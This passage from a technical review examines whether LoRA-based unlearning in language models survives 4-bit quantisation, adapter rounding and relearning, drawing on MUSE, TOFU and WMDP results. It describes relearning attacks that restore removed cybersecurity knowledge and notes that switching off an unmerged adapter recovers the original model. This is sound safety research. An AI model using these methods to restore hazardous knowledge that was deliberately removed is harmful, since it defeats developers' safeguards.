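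Abitante and colleagues proposed LoRA as a remedy in February 2026, expecting an adapter to concentrate the weight change in a few directions and make it large enough to survive rounding. This would be an advantage of adapters, although models trained with them had forgotten slowly at full precision in the GPT-Neo experiments.

### How rounding can erase a weight change

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. The simplest quantisation method divides the largest weight in a group by 8 to get a step size, then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of that step. With 8 bits, the divisor is 128, so the steps are 16 times smaller.

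Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.08, so the 4-bit step is 0.01, and another weight in the group is 0.023. A hundred AdamW updates in the same direction would change the second weight by roughly a hundred times the learning rate, or about 0.001 at a rate of 10^−5 and 0.010 at 10^−4.

| Weight | Exact value | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.023 | 0.0231 | 0.02 |
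| After the small update | 0.022 | 0.0219 | 0.02 |
| After the large update | 0.013 | 0.0131 | 0.01 |

Quantizing to 4 bits erases the small update but not the large one. Both survive at 8 bits, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that 8-bit models behaved much like full-precision ones.

Whether a small change vanishes also depends on where the weight starts. A weight of 0.0255 rounds to 0.03, but the same small update lowers it to 0.0245, which rounds to 0.02, so the change becomes ten times as large as intended. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, a change of a tenth of a step moves one weight in ten by a whole step and leaves the other nine unchanged. Rounding therefore preserves the update on average, but adds noise that can be much larger than the update.

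Zhang and colleagues got these scores on MUSE News for gradient ascent (GA) with a KL term, which penalises drift from the original model's output probabilities on the retain set:

| Model | Precision | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Full | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Original | 4-bit | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Unlearned | Full | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
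| Unlearned | 4-bit | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Retrained | 4-bit | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

At 4 bits, the unlearned model is within four points of the quantised original on every score. The damage to retained knowledge has also mostly gone, which suggests that rounding wiped out most of the update. Two more elaborate quantisation methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave similar results.

In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue instead that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of weight space and that rounding pushes it out. They simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during training and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. For the 4-bit model in the table, this lowered forget-set knowledge from 50.9 to 33.0, but it also lowered retain-set knowledge from 45.8 to 38.9. A narrow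 region would explain why the forgetting is fragile, but less easily why rounding repairs retained knowledge, so lost updates probably contribute too.

Quantisation can also make a model appear to have forgotten more than it has. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that rounding to 4 bits lowered the original model's verbatim score on News by 10.9 points and the retrained model's by only 0.2. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that text-overlap scores fell after quantisation in many of the 150 unlearned models in its benchmark. A low score at 4 bits may therefore reflect general damage, so the right baseline is the quantised original.

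### Merged adapters on MUSE

Abitante and colleagues unlearned both MUSE corpora from Llama-2-7B. They tested six losses with full-parameter training, but tested LoRA only on the four that include a retain term. They merged each adapter into the model before rounding, so the unlearning update went through the same rounding as the rest of the weights. These are the 4-bit scores, with full-parameter unlearning first in each pair and LoRA second:

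| Corpus | Loss | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy | Knowledge, retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books | None (original) | 94.78 | 36.35 | −60.41 | 51.05 |
| Books | GD | 0.00 / 0.00 | 28.77 / 26.43 | −23.65 / −3.77 | 53.79 / 53.16 |
| Books | GA with KL | 0.00 / 0.14 | 23.64 / 0.00 | −25.68 / −5.86 | 44.13 / 50.30 |
| Books | NPO with retain training | 41.18 / 20.30 | 25.64 / 36.64 | −58.45 / −58.91 | 50.17 / 58.10 |
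| Books | NPO with KL | 38.65 / 17.03 | 26.00 / 24.33 | −57.87 / −56.88 | 48.50 / 42.02 |
| News | None (original) | 46.35 | 55.10 | −99.79 | 49.70 |
| News | GD | 42.07 / 40.22 | 48.19 / 48.15 | −99.79 / −99.79 | 40.06 / 44.82 |
| News | GA with KL | 43.38 / 41.72 | 53.24 / 53.68 | −99.51 / −99.74 | 44.18 / 47.77 |
| News | NPO with retain training | 23.91 / 37.78 | 47.63 / 49.09 | −87.53 / −99.72 | 44.01 / 46.40 |
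| News | NPO with KL | 22.09 / 28.24 | 46.80 / 48.40 | −87.63 / −95.42 | 44.76 / 39.96 |

LoRA improved utility most on Books, where it raised retain-set knowledge from 50.17 to 58.10 under NPO with retain training. On News, it raised the score from 40.06 to 44.82 under gradient difference (GD). The privacy score for GA with KL on Books moved from −25.68 to −5.86, closer to the ideal of zero.

LoRA did worse in several other cases. On News, NPO with KL was worse on all four scores, and NPO with retain training forgot less, with a verbatim score of 37.78 against 23.91. On Books, NPO with KL reproduced less of the text but lost 6.5 points of retained knowledge.

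It is harder to say how much of this is due to quantisation. In the full-parameter runs, no verbatim or knowledge score on the forget set rose by more than 1.4 points at 4 bits, so the return of forgotten material that LoRA was supposed to prevent barely occurred in the baseline. On News, the two GA-based losses had removed hardly anything even before quantisation. With GD, for example, the full-parameter model scored 52.15 on verbatim reproduction, against 56.85 for the original model.

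The privacy gain on Books was also present at full precision, where the score was −24.66 without LoRA and −3.67 with it, so LoRA changed the unlearning itself. Rounding then moved the LoRA model's score slightly outside the range of −5 to +5 that Lee and colleagues accept. The same model had probably forgotten too much, since it scored zero on questions about the novels, whereas the retrained model that Zhang and colleagues used scored 24.1 at 4 bits.

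NPO with retain training on Books is the best evidence that LoRA helps a model withstand quantisation. Retained knowledge fell by 1.6 points with LoRA and by 9.9 without it. But the LoRA model still answered questions about the novels as well as the quantised original did (36.64 against 36.35), so it had mainly forgotten how to recite them. It also scored higher than the quantised original on retained knowledge, which suggests that training on the retain set had strengthened that knowledge. Abitante and colleagues measured utility only on that set, so the gain may not extend to other knowledge.

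### Low rank or a higher learning rate

Abitante and colleagues point to several features of LoRA, not only its low rank. They say that low rank allows a higher learning rate without ruining the model, that the scaling factor α can enlarge the update further, and that a developer can confine adapters to chosen layers. Confining adapters to chosen layers can't explain their results, because their search favoured putting adapters on every linear layer.

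They trained the adapters at learning rates of 10^−4 and 7 × 10^−4 and ran no full-parameter training at those rates. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that forgetting at a high learning rate can survive quantization without LoRA. Their method, SURE, trains at 10^−4 but updates only the modules with the largest forget-set gradients, typically the top 1% or 10%. On Books, with NPO and retain training, the verbatim score after ordinary unlearning rose from 3.2 to 66.0 when the model was quantized to 4 bits. With SURE, the score was 0.0 both before and after quantization, but retained knowledge was about ten points lower.

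Some restriction on the training does seem to help at a learning rate of 10^−4. Updating every weight at that rate left almost no retained knowledge under three of the four losses, with scores between 0.0 and 1.6. The fourth, NPO with retain training, kept a score of 54.2, but the model's score on general factual questions fell from 9.1 to 3.0. An adapter may act as a similar restriction, allowing large updates with less damage to the rest of the model.

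Low rank could also help more directly, because a change concentrated in a few directions is easier to distinguish from rounding noise. If unlearning changes every weight in a 4096 by 4096 matrix by a tenth of a rounding step, rounding adds noise whose largest singular value is about 38 steps. When the changes form a rank-one pattern, the update's largest singular value is about 410 steps, more than ten times that of the noise. When their signs are random, it is only about 13 steps, too small to distinguish from the noise. Real full-parameter updates lie somewhere between these extremes, so the example shows only that rank could matter at a fixed update size.

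The most natural reading is that the size of the update matters most and that low rank helps mainly by making a large update tolerable. But the learning rate alone doesn't show how large the update was, because LoRA normally needs about ten times the rate of full-parameter training. A better test would match the two methods on the total change in the weights, then count how many weights round to a different value and measure how much forgetting survives. The same test would check a possible drawback of low rank. *BLADE* values adapters for keeping weights close to their original values, but weights that stay too close are the most likely to round back to those values.

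### Rounding an adapter that stays separate

A developer can also leave the adapter unmerged, so that the layer computes Wx and BAx separately and adds them. This is common when the base model is already in 4 bits, because the adapter is small enough to keep in 16 bits. Rounding the base then can't erase the unlearning, which is stored in the adapter.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) examined the effect of reducing the adapter's precision too. They trained rank-16 adapters on a 4-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, then simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapters. They also merged some adapters, saved the models in 16 bits and reloaded them with real 4-bit quantisation. The table gives accuracy on the forget set, where lower is better. The SalUn method updates only the weights most relevant to forgetting.

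| Method | Separate adapter, 16-bit | Separate adapter, simulated 4-bit | Merged, 16-bit | Merged, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GA | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| GD | 0.008 | 0.151 | 0.043 | 0.003 |

Methods that barely forgot anything scored about 0.6, so rounding the adapter undid much, but not all, of GA's forgetting. Accuracy on the retain set hardly changed. Real 4-bit quantisation after merging restored none of the forgotten knowledge.

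A larger update is more likely to survive rounding in a merged model, because the rounding step there depends on the size of the base weights. In a separate adapter, the step depends on the adapter's own largest values, so scaling up the adapter also scales up the step, and small entries are still lost. Suppose a row of B contains 0.7 and 0.04. With a step of 0.1, it rounds to 0.7 and 0. Multiplying the row by ten gives 7 and 0.4, but the step also grows to 1, so the row rounds to 7 and 0.

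Errors in the two factors also combine. If rounding adds E to B and F to A, the adapter's product becomes

(B + E)(A + F) = BA + EA + BF + EF

The last three terms are errors, and they grow in proportion to the adapter. A high learning rate or a large α can therefore protect a merged update, as Abitante and colleagues intended, without protecting an adapter that is rounded separately. Where the damaged adapter no longer cancels the base model's knowledge, that knowledge can reappear in the model's outputs.

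This reconciles the two papers, but some of the results in *DurableUn* are doubtful. Khan and Sohel attribute the merged result to 4-bit rounding compressing the adapter's contribution. That should weaken the forgetting, yet accuracy on the forget set fell. They report no retain-set accuracy for the merged models, so general damage could partly explain the low scores. Their simulated 8-bit scores are 0.000 for every method, including NPO, which had barely forgotten anything and scored 0.636 before rounding. Such slight rounding should not do that to a working model, so their conclusion that 8 bits is harmless is unreliable. When they actually quantised merged models to 8 bits, GA's score rose from 0.070 to 0.110.

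The choice of data raises further doubts. The description of the experiment doesn't mention first training the model on TOFU's invented authors. Without that step, the model would have had no knowledge of them to recover, and the scores would mostly reflect predictable wording. The effect also appeared only on TOFU. On a set of facts about well-known historical figures, simulated 4-bit rounding lowered GA's forget-set accuracy from 0.110 to 0.030, and on MUSE News the ordinary methods had removed almost no knowledge even before rounding.

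Their own method, which trains against simulated rounding, kept forget-set accuracy near 0.04 at every precision. But its retain-set accuracy was also about 0.04, compared with more than 0.5 for GA, so the forgetting was hardly selective.

### Further training

Relearning is further training that brings forgotten knowledge back, intentionally or not. The usual test is to retrain the model on part of the forgotten material and question it about the rest. If the model recovers answers that were not in the new training data, much of that knowledge must still have been in its weights.

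In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B with full-parameter unlearning. GA lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 25.1%, about the level of guessing. After relearning, accuracy on the questions held out of the new training returned to 57.0%, and NPO did no better.

The recovery fits their finding that unlearning acts mostly on the activations' few dominant directions, which relearning restores first. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change that T steps of relearning undo along a direction is about

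1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If relearning has undone 95% of the change along a strong direction, it has undone only 3% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64, using GA, NPO and two losses that act on internal activations. The pattern was the same as with full-parameter training at every rank. This makes sense, because a few directions account for most of the variance and even a rank-8 adapter can act on them. The experiment shows that low rank doesn't move forgetting into more robust directions. They don't report how accurate the LoRA models were after relearning, so it's unclear whether relearning undoes more or less of the forgetting with adapters than with full-parameter training.

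To address this, the researchers remove the dominant directions from the forgetting loss so that training has to work on the weaker ones. Combined with a gradient filter, this limited accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions to 31.6% after relearning. A developer could use the same loss with an adapter, but the researchers tested it only with full-parameter training.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. After Khan and Sohel briefly trained their LoRA-unlearned models on unrelated instructions, forget-set accuracy rose from 0.028 to 0.436 for GA and from 0.011 to 0.222 for SalUn. Low rank therefore did not prevent the recovery, although the doubts about what their accuracy metric measures also apply here.

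### Suppression and removal

A model that no longer gives the forgotten answers may have lost the knowledge, or may only have learned not to use it. Rounding its weights and training it further help to tell these apart, because a model that never had the data has nothing to recover. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the retrained Books model to 4 bits, its verbatim score went from 14.3 to 13.6. An unlearned model's score should change as little, and the model should learn related material no faster than the retrained one.

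4-bit rounding is a weaker test of forgetting than relearning, because a large update can survive rounding while only hiding what the model knows. Abitante and colleagues did not put any of the merged models they compressed through relearning.

The case for calling the forgetting suppression is much clearer when the adapter is kept separate. A standard adapter leaves the original weights W unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the adapter recovers the original model exactly, with no retraining. FILA and ReGLU complicate this because they move part of W into the adapter at the start. Switching off their adapter leaves a model without some components of W. That model may work badly, but this doesn't show that the forgotten knowledge was only in the missing components.

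Once an adapter is merged into the base weights, it can no longer be switched off. Merging alone doesn't turn suppression into removal, although a merged low-rank change can permanently remove something if it cancels the right component of W. Merging also exposes the forgetting to rounding. Keeping a separate 16-bit adapter avoids this, but the adapter can then be switched off. Only the company can do this while the model runs on its own servers, but anyone can once the weights are published.
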